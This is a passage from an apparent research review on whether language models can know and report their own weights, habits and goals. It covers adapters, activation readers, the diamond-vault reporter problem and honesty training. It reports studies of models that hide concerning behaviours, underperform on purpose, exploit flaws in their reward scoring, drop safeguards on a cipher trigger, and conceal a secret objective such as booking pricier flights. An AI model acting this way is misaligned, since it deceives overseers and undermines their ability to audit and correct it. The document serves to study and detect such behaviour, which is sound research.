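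Chang and Lipson trained a network with 20,100 parameters to output its own parameters. It couldn't output them all at once because every extra output needs at least one extra parameter, as *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) explains. Chang and Lipson therefore gave the network the position of one parameter at a time and had it output that parameter's value. About 2 million fixed random numbers connected the position to the first layer, and the network didn't have to reproduce those.

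The best version's guesses of its own parameters were off by 0.0065 on average, compared with 0.067 before training. The researchers alternated ordinary training with steps that replaced the parameters with the network's own guesses. Without the ordinary training, these steps quickly shrank every parameter to zero. When they also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, it scored 90.4%, against 96.3% for an identical network trained only on the digits, and it got worse at reproducing itself as training went on. A network can therefore learn a rough copy of its parameters with the help of ordinary training, but the copy takes up capacity that other tasks also need.

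### Doing the opposite of the prediction

Suppose someone tells a model to predict whether its next answer will be "yes" or "no", and then to give the other answer. If the model follows the instructions, its prediction will be wrong whichever answer it predicts. An outsider who sees the prediction can forecast the answer perfectly, as long as they don't tell the model their forecast.

The model may do better if it can predict a probability. Let q be the probability of "yes" that it predicts, and R(q) the actual probability once it has made that prediction. The prediction is correct if

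q = R(q)

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains a 1954 result by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, independently, Herbert Simon. If R, the function from prediction to outcome, is continuous, at least one correct prediction exists. On a square plot of outcome against prediction, R is an unbroken line from the left side to the right, so it must touch the diagonal where the prediction equals the outcome.

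Let q be the predicted probability that a contrary model says "yes", and R the actual probability. If the model says "yes" with probability 1 − q, then a prediction of one half is correct. But if it says "yes" whenever q is below one half and "no" otherwise, R jumps from 1 to 0 and no prediction is correct. Christiano wanted a continuity condition to exclude this paradox.

Researchers have studied the same problem for programs that predict other programs. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, avoiding contradiction by sometimes answering at random. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a program obtains its own source code by the quine trick, queries such a device about itself, and outputs the opposite of the answer, so the device has to answer "yes" exactly half the time. *A Formal Solution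 to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that these devices exist mathematically, but that no program can compute one.

A prediction of one half is correct here but doesn't help us predict what the model will say. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds the same problem in social forecasting. Forecasters can always find predictions that match the frequencies those predictions bring about, but the predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

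A more realistic case is a model that predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer under pressure. Suppose that predicting a high rate puts it on its guard, so that

R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q

If the model predicts that it will give in 60% of the time, it gives in only 30% of the time, and if it predicts 30%, it gives in 45% of the time. The only correct prediction is 40%.

But rewarding accuracy may not produce that prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring prediction is almost never the self-consistent one, because a forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. If we score the model in the example by squared error, its best prediction is 42.5%, although it would then give in 38.75% of the time. Its expected error is 0.2388, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent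 prediction. The distortion is small here, but it would be larger if the prediction had more influence on the behaviour.

Forecasts about the world have the same difficulty when they affect what they forecast. If drivers hear that a road will be clear, so many may take it that it becomes congested. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private predictions, and only the public ones can change the outcome. A model can often keep its prediction private too, by making it in one conversation and acting in another. The retailer's model doesn't consult a forecast before it picks a kettle, so it can predict its choice correctly.

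However, predicting in a separate conversation doesn't help if the model is told to do the opposite of whatever it would predict. The copy that acts can work out the same prediction and contradict it, so self-simulation fails too. An outsider with more computing power can still predict the model correctly, but it would fail to predict itself if given the same instruction.

### Layers that run too late

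Within one forward pass, a layer cannot use what later layers compute. If layer 50 of a model represents the difference between two prices, only the layers after it can turn this into a report in the same pass. No layer can do this for what the last layer computes, because the model uses that layer's output only to choose a word.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) shows how this can limit introspection. The researchers injected a concept into one of five sentences in a 32-layer model. The model's introspection worked for injections in the first few layers but failed from about layer 15 on. After an injection at layer 2, the components that carry information between words located the altered sentence best in layers 4 to 8. The paper concludes that a late injection leaves too little computation for the model to notice and respond to it. The cut-off varies between models, and Pearson-Vogel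 and colleagues traced injections inside Qwen that covered layers 21 to 42 of 64.

Once the model has produced a word, the next pass can use some of what the previous one computed. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two routes. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier words, allows layer 51 to read what layer 50 computed at an earlier word, but never allows layer 10 to do so. The chosen word itself goes back in at the bottom, where every layer can use it. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries at most

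log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

The word a model produces is the only direct trace of its last layer's output. To report the probabilities it gave the other words, the model would have to compute them again.

A model that writes out intermediate text uses the second route repeatedly. If it writes "the first kettle is £13 cheaper", its early layers can use this conclusion from then on. But 100 words carry at most about 1,700 bits, while a layer with 8,000 activations of 16 bits holds 128,000 bits. The text is therefore a short summary of the model's activity, and it may be wrong. Anyone who reads the text gets the same information, so the model has no privileged access to what it passes to its early layers this way.

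Models have similar trouble with facts about the world. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" in one pass, a model has to identify John Lennon before it reaches the layers that can supply Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the first step happens in lower layers and the second in higher ones, which may not contain the fact needed for it. The paper also found that copying the result from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the failures.

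Layer order isn't the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on fictional facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but could name the birthplace of someone's spouse only if they wrote out the steps. About half of the facts should have been in the right layer order by chance, so if order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered some questions without writing out the steps. They did no better than guessing, even when the researchers trained the two sets of facts into suitable layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also reports that the final answer sometimes becomes detectable before the intermediate one.

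The limit also depends on the architecture. Tirosh and colleagues built models that pass the probabilities of up to 1,024 possible next words back to the first layer. Other models run the same layers several times, which might let them inspect their earlier activity. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested one small family of these models and found that they detected injected concepts mainly when the injection came in the final loop. So a route back to earlier layers doesn't guarantee that a model will use it for introspection. Last Week in AI describes reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses some form of recurrence, though OpenAI says the model's written reasoning remains legible.

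### Describing a model while training it

Chang and Lipson called their loss "a moving target" because every update that improved the network's predictions of its own parameters also changed those parameters. Training a model to report its habits can similarly change the habits. A trainer might find that the retailer's model picks the cheaper product 95% of the time and train it to report that rate, then find that the training has reduced the rate to 93%.

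The obvious remedy is to measure the habit again and retrain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe when this procedure settles down for predictive models that influence their own data. In the theorem they present, the distance from a stable point shrinks in each round by at least the factor

εβ / γ

provided that this is below 1. Here ε is how much the data shift when the parameters change, β is how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to that shift, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the factor is 0.5, at most 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds. The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have, so it offers trainers of language models an analogy and no guarantee.

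Even a stable result may not be the one the trainer wanted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, in which a model fits its predictions to the data, from *steering*, in which it changes the data to fit its predictions. Similarly, a self-description can become accurate because the model has learned about its habit or because the habit has changed to match the description. To find out what the model was like beforehand, the trainer has to compare its new behaviour with the old. Freezing the original parameters and training a separate adapter to describe them would keep those parameters from changing, but the description would leave out the adapter.

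This theory comes from predictions about the world, such as a video service's guess that someone will like a film, which makes them more likely to watch it. Many social facts, unlike geographical ones, change in response to predictions. Once training ends, self-knowledge even has an advantage, because a model's knowledge of who is prime minister goes out of date, while its knowledge of its own parameters stays correct until somebody changes them.

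### A model that opens its own weight file

Suppose a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters can use a computer and finds the file that contains them. The file is 140 gigabytes, far too long to read as text, so the model has to write programs to analyse it or to run the network it contains.

Current models can learn something from such files. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises experiments by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who showed GPT-6 Astra the parameters of small game-playing networks. Astra correctly named the game each network had learned. With a limited number of test runs, it also repaired a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra edited 0.016% of that model's parameters, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

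In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether reading the parameters was what helped. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted an unusual pattern in most of them, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. Without tools, Astra found the pattern in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 parameters, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 parameters. It did just as well when the calculator gave it only the networks' predictions, not their parameters.

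In these experiments, Astra examined other networks. The procedure would be the same if the file were its own, except perhaps for the scale, since 70 billion parameters is nearly two million times as many as Liu and Yang's largest network had. Another model with the same file and tools could learn the same things. Astra would even need outside evidence, such as the file's name, to know that the file was its own.

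The model would therefore learn about itself as an outsider does. Its report might still count as introspection under the lightweight definition, because the parameters caused the file's contents and the file caused the report. But this case is much like that of the feverish sleeper reading the thermometer, and definitions that require privileged access exclude both.

### What remains peculiar to self-knowledge

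Access to the weight file avoids three of the limits. The file's contents needn't fit inside the model's parameters, a program can examine the layers in any order, and reading the file changes no parameters. These limits concern storage, the route information takes, and the timing of training, and all of them can apply to facts about the world too. They make some self-knowledge harder to get, but the difference is only one of degree.

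The file doesn't help a model predict its own behavior if it does the opposite of what it would predict. The program that contradicted the device's forecast already had its complete source code. A traffic forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret, but a model can't hide a prediction from a copy of itself that can work it out. In this strict form, the limit applies only to self-knowledge.

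It is also very narrow, and it doesn't undermine Christiano's argument. His answerer only has to state what the model knows, and a model doesn't know an answer that it can't work out. For ordinary habits, a developer can avoid most of the problem by asking for the prediction in one conversation and testing the behaviour in another.

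## Can a model be trained to describe its own weights?

A model that analyses its own weight file learns about itself as an outsider would. Researchers have also tried to train models to describe the behaviour their weights produce, using the same gradient descent that teaches a model geography. The main obstacle is finding correct descriptions of a model's behaviour to train on.

### Planting a habit to know the answer

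One way around this is to choose the answer first and then build a model that fits it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start with a question, such as what topic the model was trained on, and an answer, such as Harry Potter. They tell an ordinary model to act like a Harry Potter fan and collect its replies to many prompts. Then they fine-tune a copy of a base model on those replies, so that the copy acts like a fan even without being told to.

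After making thousands of copies with different topics, they train a single adapter, A, to work on top of any of them. In simplified form, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where Mᵢ is one of the n copies, Mᵢ ⊕ A is that copy with the adapter attached, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the right answer. This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on example answers. Only the adapter changes, so the copies keep their habits. Goel and colleagues call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, because a "weight diff" is the change that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights.

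The method needs many copies because an adapter trained on only one could learn to say "Harry Potter" whatever the weights were. When thousands of copies get the same question, the prompt gives no clue to the right answer for each copy. The adapter can then beat a fixed guess only if its answer depends on what fine-tuning did to the copy it is attached to. This avoids the problem that undermined some tests of whether models can read their own activations, where the text of the prompt revealed the answer.

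The retailer from the earlier example could use this method. It would plant other shopping habits in copies of its base model, train an adapter to state them, and attach the adapter to the model that picks the cheaper kettle.

### Topics and headlines

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message starts with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked the copies of Qwen3-4B what topic they were trained on, the answers scored 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it. An investigator who asked each copy 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic from its replies scored 1.38.

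The question to the adapter didn't include the code, so the copies were describing a habit they weren't displaying at the time. The adapter also worked on copies with a type of trigger it hadn't been trained on, an invisible character at a random place in the message. It scored 4.58 on those copies.

In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 news stories that all expanded on one invented headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. None of the stories contained the headline. A new adapter learned to state the headline and scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for direct questions. Here each copy learned something more like a fact about the world than a habit, and the same training procedure worked for both.

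The two adapters weren't interchangeable, though. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set. Each adapter was trained on only one question and one type of answer, so there was little reason to expect it to work on another. The result is therefore weak evidence that models store habits and events differently.

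### A trigger the model uses but can't name

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters failed on all 100 test copies of each of the five models. With 1,000 possible codes, blind guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and the adapters apparently did no better.

To explain this, the researchers compare a copy to a program built on a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program applies this function to its input and prints "yes" only if the result matches a stored string. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but the input that makes it do so appears nowhere in the program. Similarly, a copy has to be able to produce remarks about basketball, so an adapter only has to set these off. But the copy only has to recognise the code, not produce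 it.

Goel and colleagues admit that this is partly speculation. The analogy also exaggerates the difficulty, since an outsider who knew the trigger was a three-digit code could try all 1,000. The analogy better fits Shah's example of a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. That model could recognise the factors by multiplying them, but no practical search would find them.

The training loss may be another reason for the failure. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested an adapter on nine models that had learned to drop their usual safeguards when a request arrived in a cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports revealed the missing safeguards at least once, but they never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, and fine-tuning had trained the models to produce only the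 replies. If Goel and colleagues' copies learned the same way, they too had no practice producing their triggers.

### A wider range of habits

Shenoy and colleagues wanted an adapter that could report habits unlike those it had trained on. They fine-tuned versions of a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to show eight kinds of behaviour, including harmless quirks, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. Some models followed a simple rule, such as always buying the cheapest home, so the retailer's model would closely resemble cases the adapter had already seen. They removed explicit mentions of these rules from the training replies and mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the adapter from relying on superficial traces of fine-tuning.

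They then added a stage of direct preference optimization, the same kind of training that had made OLMo able to detect injected concepts. A grader scored the adapter's reports from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower. They did this to discourage it from inventing habits.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each of which has one of 14 concerning behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of a tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examined a model's internals.

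These figures measure how much the adapter helps an investigator, who can ask further questions and needs only one correct guess in ten. They don't measure how often a single report is right. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-14B, the share of correct reports on AuditBench levelled off at about 10% as the training covered more kinds of behaviour.

On new behaviours of the kinds covered in training, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of behaviour also raised the share, from 20.5% with one kind to 64.4% with seven.

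The adapter was worse at explaining why a model had its habits. One test model had learned dozens of habits that all exploited flaws in how its answers were scored. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported their shared purpose. This is probably because the adapter's training answers described what each model did, which seldom had a larger purpose.

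### Habits that every copy shares

These adapters learn to describe what fine-tuning has changed, but most of a model's dispositions existed before fine-tuning, and every copy shares them. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter can report such a disposition. They used an AuditBench model as their base model and planted other behaviours in copies of it. They trained an adapter to report only the planted behaviours, then asked the base model about the habit it already had.

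They did this for two habits, and the model reported them in 8% and 10% of its answers. When they added the same habits after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, the model never reported either habit.

The lower rates make sense because all the copies had the shared habit, but it was never the right answer during training, so an adapter that mentioned it would have increased its loss. The rates were still above zero, which is more surprising. This suggests that the adapters learn something more general than how to spot a difference from the base model, though two habits are a small sample.

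The adapter also reported habits that weren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original base model, many of its reports described behaviours from the training set that this model didn't have. On two models that deliberately underperformed, the adapter claimed some form of underperformance in 33.0% of its answers, but it made the same claim in 15.8% of its answers about models that didn't. Suppose that one model in ten underperforms and that these rates hold for all of them. A single claim of underperformance would then be right only about 19% of the time:

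(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Some of the adapter's answers evidently reflect expectations learned in training. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless professional roles to the training set, adapters' average rate of reporting one group of harmful traits fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the models with those traits hadn't changed. They suspect that so many examples of helpful behaviour biased the adapter against predicting anything harmful.

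### Does the adapter find self-knowledge or create it?

An adapter might teach a model to work out its habits, or only help it state something it could already have stated. To find out which, Shenoy and colleagues tried to get the same effect with as little training as possible. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector to the activations at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. A rank-1 adapter in one layer performed 68.9% as well as a full adapter in every layer.

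Because the vector is the same for every copy and every question, the description of a particular habit has to come from the copy itself, in a form the rest of the model can turn into words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters draw out a latent ability. This fits the earlier finding that one constant vector greatly improved Gemma's reports of injected concepts. Rewarding models for correct one-line answers had a similar effect on their knowledge of the world.

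The argument works for the vector but not necessarily for the full adapter. In the comparison of model sizes, Qwen models without an adapter were right less than 10% of the time. If the starting rate was similar here, more than three-quarters of the reports were still wrong with the vector. The full adapter did much better, but it may have added something new to the model, as Singh and colleagues warned about training models to detect injections. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which they would have to test separately.

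### Changes that nobody planned

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer support may make it more willing to answer harmful requests without meaning to. Nobody chose this change, so there is no planted answer for an adapter to learn. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, measured such changes instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and tested them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A grader scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The change in a category is

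Δe = e(fine-tuned model) − e(base model)

where e is the average score in that category. An increase of 0.08 or more counts as "slightly riskier" and one of 0.60 or more as "substantially riskier", with matching labels for decreases.

The researchers trained adapters to report these labels for nine of the categories. They also designed a new type of adapter that separately receives what the base weights compute and what fine-tuning adds, whereas an ordinary adapter receives only the input to each layer. In the hardest test, the adapters had to classify a model as having become safer, riskier or neither, when both the model and the category were new to them. The table shows how often each method was right.

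| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier that reads activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The ordinary adapter did worse than a fixed answer, and the new one was clearly better only on Qwen. All the trained methods beat the fixed answer on a measure that weights the three labels equally, so they had learned something. They also did better when only the models were new. In that test, the ordinary adapter scored 71.6% on Qwen, compared with 64.6% for the fixed answer. But when only the categories were new, the classifier had the best average results. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores don't show a clear practical advantage for training a model to describe itself. They see more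 promise in the adapters' written reports, which covered the real changes better than the models' own descriptions did.

These results are far weaker than those for planted topics, but planting may not explain the difference. Yoshida and colleagues had 213 models, while Goel and colleagues had thousands, and a shift of 0.08 on a five-point scale is much subtler than a preference for basketball.

To see how the adapters produce a verdict, they also took pairs of models that had changed in opposite directions, asked both the same question, and swapped activations between them. Swaps in late layers, just before the model wrote "safer" or "riskier", changed the verdict most. Swapping what the base weights computed had more effect than swapping what the adapters contributed, so the model seems to produce its verdict largely with its base weights.

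### Describing a mechanism

A model could also learn to describe how it produces an answer, using training labels from experiments on its internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave a model the words "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of new swaps. It was completely right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 5.0% for Qwen without training.

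In another task, a multiple-choice question included a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict what its answer would be without the hint. After training, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen was right 8.9% of the time and rarely said that removing the hint would change its answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently teach a model some facts about its own mechanisms. Li, Guo and colleagues also conclude that models have privileged access to these facts, but one of their comparisons makes this doubtful. They trained several models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B, for example that one responds to city names. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. For descriptions of whole activations, the two Llama models scored 49.7 and 49.3, and Qwen scored 21.1.

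Binder and colleagues' tests of self-prediction didn't compare a model with a near-twin. Llama 3 is close to being a near-twin of the newer model, and it described the newer model's features as well as the newer model did, so being the same model gave no advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that having similar activations helps instead. After they taught a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to translate the smaller model's activations into its own, its score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. They didn't test a close relative on the swaps or the hints, so a model may still have privileged access in those tasks.

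A model needs less training data to explain a model similar to itself. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Labels from experiments on a model's internals take a lot of resources to produce, so it makes sense to train the model itself or a closely related one. Even training the model itself isn't strictly self-description, because the researchers trained one copy to explain another, frozen copy.

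### Handing the activations to a reader

If a close relative can describe a model's features, researchers could give it the model's activations and ask about those. Researchers call this task LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to do it for many kinds of question. The reader gets a prompt with placeholders in it, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation from the other model:

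h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the reader's own activation, v is the one from the other model, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their sizes. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in concept injection, but the reader has learned that the added vector is something to answer questions about.

The reader's training data was much easier to produce than thousands of models with planted habits. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, and in many of them the reader had to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Any text can supply examples of this kind, because the correct answers are already in it.

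The readers were not trained on any fine-tuned models, but they could still find some of what fine-tuning had added. When tested on Cywiński and colleagues' models that deny knowing the user's gender, the reader identified the gender more accurately than other methods that examine a model's internals. It also found the secret word in a guessing game 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods.

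However, a reader might do well without learning anything about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested readers on questions such as what currency a country uses. A Llama reader given another copy's activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary Llama given only the text. Another program could also reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good on most of the tasks. A reader could therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge.

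To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people. When the facts fitted the people's names, as a Spanish name fits a Spanish birthplace, one reader named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people, it was right only 3% of the time. In the reverse test, only the reader had learned about the invented people. It still answered correctly between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question, so it was attributing its own knowledge to the target.

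Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Their readers for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% without training, and their reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%, so the readers must be getting some information from the target's weights. But the fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly, so asking the model is a better way to get these facts. The readers also tend to guess when they don't know, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as one reason readers are hard to evaluate, and predicts that the biggest improvements will come from better training tasks that need no labels.

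### An ordinary algorithm with unusual data

None of these methods needed a special algorithm to teach a model about itself. They all minimise the usual loss on correct answers, and the extra stage of preference training is standard too. Yoshida and colleagues' new adapter comes closest to being specialised, but its advantage over an ordinary adapter was uneven.

Training a model to describe its own weights differs from teaching it capital cities because the trainer has to keep varying the model to produce the training data. Yoshida and colleagues needed more than 320,000 graded replies to label 213 models, and Goel and colleagues had to build each of their thousands of copies. Several of the adapters' weaknesses can be traced to this data. They are worst at reporting habits that all the copies share, which are never the right answer in training, and they invent habits of the kinds they often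 had to report in training.

Better data may not be enough to teach an adapter to report triggers. Goel and colleagues had the right code for every copy they trained on, and their adapters still learned nothing useful. If a copy can only recognise its code, more labels won't help an adapter state it in a single answer. Goel and colleagues suggest letting models combine introspection with a search, in which they try possible triggers and see what each one does.

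## Does honesty about the world carry over to honesty about oneself?

Teaching adapters to report planted habits takes hundreds or thousands of specially altered models. If Christiano's fourth premise is right, a developer should be able to do without these models by training a model to answer honestly where people can check the answers, and expect it to be honest about itself too. But the training might teach the model something other than honesty, or the honesty might not extend to the model's own habits and goals.

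### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues described the first of these problems in 2021 using an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, works out what is happening and predicts what a camera will show. The developers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on simple break-ins that people can follow on video, and hope that it will also answer honestly about break-ins that people can't follow.

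Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and says where it is. A *human simulator* looks only at the AI's actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and says that. As long as people judge every training case correctly,

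loss(direct translator) = loss(human simulator)

If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

The problem is still open. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the 2026 impossibility theorem shows that rewarding answers that look right can't guarantee a translator. Recent lie-detection experiments have also been discouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and often did worse than larger prompted models.

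### What people expect an AI to say

Christiano and colleagues chose examples about objective properties of the outside world and set aside what the AI is "trying" to do. But the same two reporters could answer questions about the model itself. Asked how the retailer's model chooses between kettles, a direct translator would say the model picks the cheaper one. A human simulator would say what a person would believe. A person who had seen the model's last 300 choices would give the right answer, but one who hadn't would probably say the model weighs price, quality and the customer's needs.

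If all the training questions are about the world, a model could also learn to translate honestly when asked about diamonds and capital cities, but recite a standard description of an AI assistant when asked about itself. Its training loss would be as low as that of a model that was honest about both. So even a method that reliably produced honest answers about the world might not produce honest answers about the model. Whether it does depends on how models generalise, which researchers can only find out by experiment.

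### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model learned to produce both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make mistakes and admit them.

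The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book trips for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The instructions told it to keep this objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was. They scored the yes-or-no answers by

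F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

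This is impressive, since nothing in the training mentioned hidden objectives. But the objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it, and anyone else who could read the prompt could have reported it too. In one variation, the researchers had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks and showed its transcripts to the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model did worse than before, especially at giving details, but still far better than the original. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained this way would reveal an objective stored in its parameters, and Li, Phuong and Tan warn that their results might not apply to such objectives.

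Fine-tuning also made the model less obedient. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. A model that follows its instructions less closely will keep fewer secrets, whether or not it has become more honest. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that reduced obedience is the main explanation.

Their other variations give some idea of what the model learned. When they trained it only on admitting mistakes already in the conversation, and not on making them, it revealed no details of its objectives. They also tried very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. When they trained the model to correctly call its usual answer false, most of the carry-over to hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to call that answer true, as it apparently believed, much of the carry-over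 returned.

Whether honesty about the world carries over to honesty about oneself seems to depend on training the model to say what it believes. This is some evidence that the model learned to report its own beliefs, as a direct translator would, rather than just to give the answers a well-informed person would give. This dependence is also a problem for developers, who usually know the truth better than they know what a model believes.

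### Goals that came from training

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied Claude models that were dishonest in five settings, one of which concerned a goal the model had acquired in training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty from unrelated situations. In one example, the model is instructed to play a car mechanic who plays down serious faults, and the model admits this when asked. The fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

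The best combination reached around 80% or more in three settings. In two of these, the model had lied about facts it knew, and in the third it had denied following an instruction written in code. Results were worst for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It had also learned to hide this tendency. Honesty fine-tuning got it to reveal the tendency 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

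The settings differ in too many other ways to conclude that honesty carries over less well to self-knowledge. The other four used a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. More importantly, nobody knows how much the Haiku model understood about its goal, so 36% might be close to the best possible score. In most of the other settings, the researchers could check what the model knew by removing the pressure to lie. The Haiku model had also read invented documents describing the biases, so a confession about chocolate might partly repeat those documents.

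The honesty training also covered the model itself, since many of its examples were confessions about the model's own instructions or earlier answers. A cleaner test of the fourth premise would be to train a model for honesty only on questions about the world, then ask it about a trained-in goal that it demonstrably knows about.

Such a test would also need a control group trained on ordinary conversations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that withhold facts about the world and found that a standard set of instructions and answers, not designed to teach honesty, produced high honesty scores. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues included such controls, and their honesty examples worked clearly better than the controls did.

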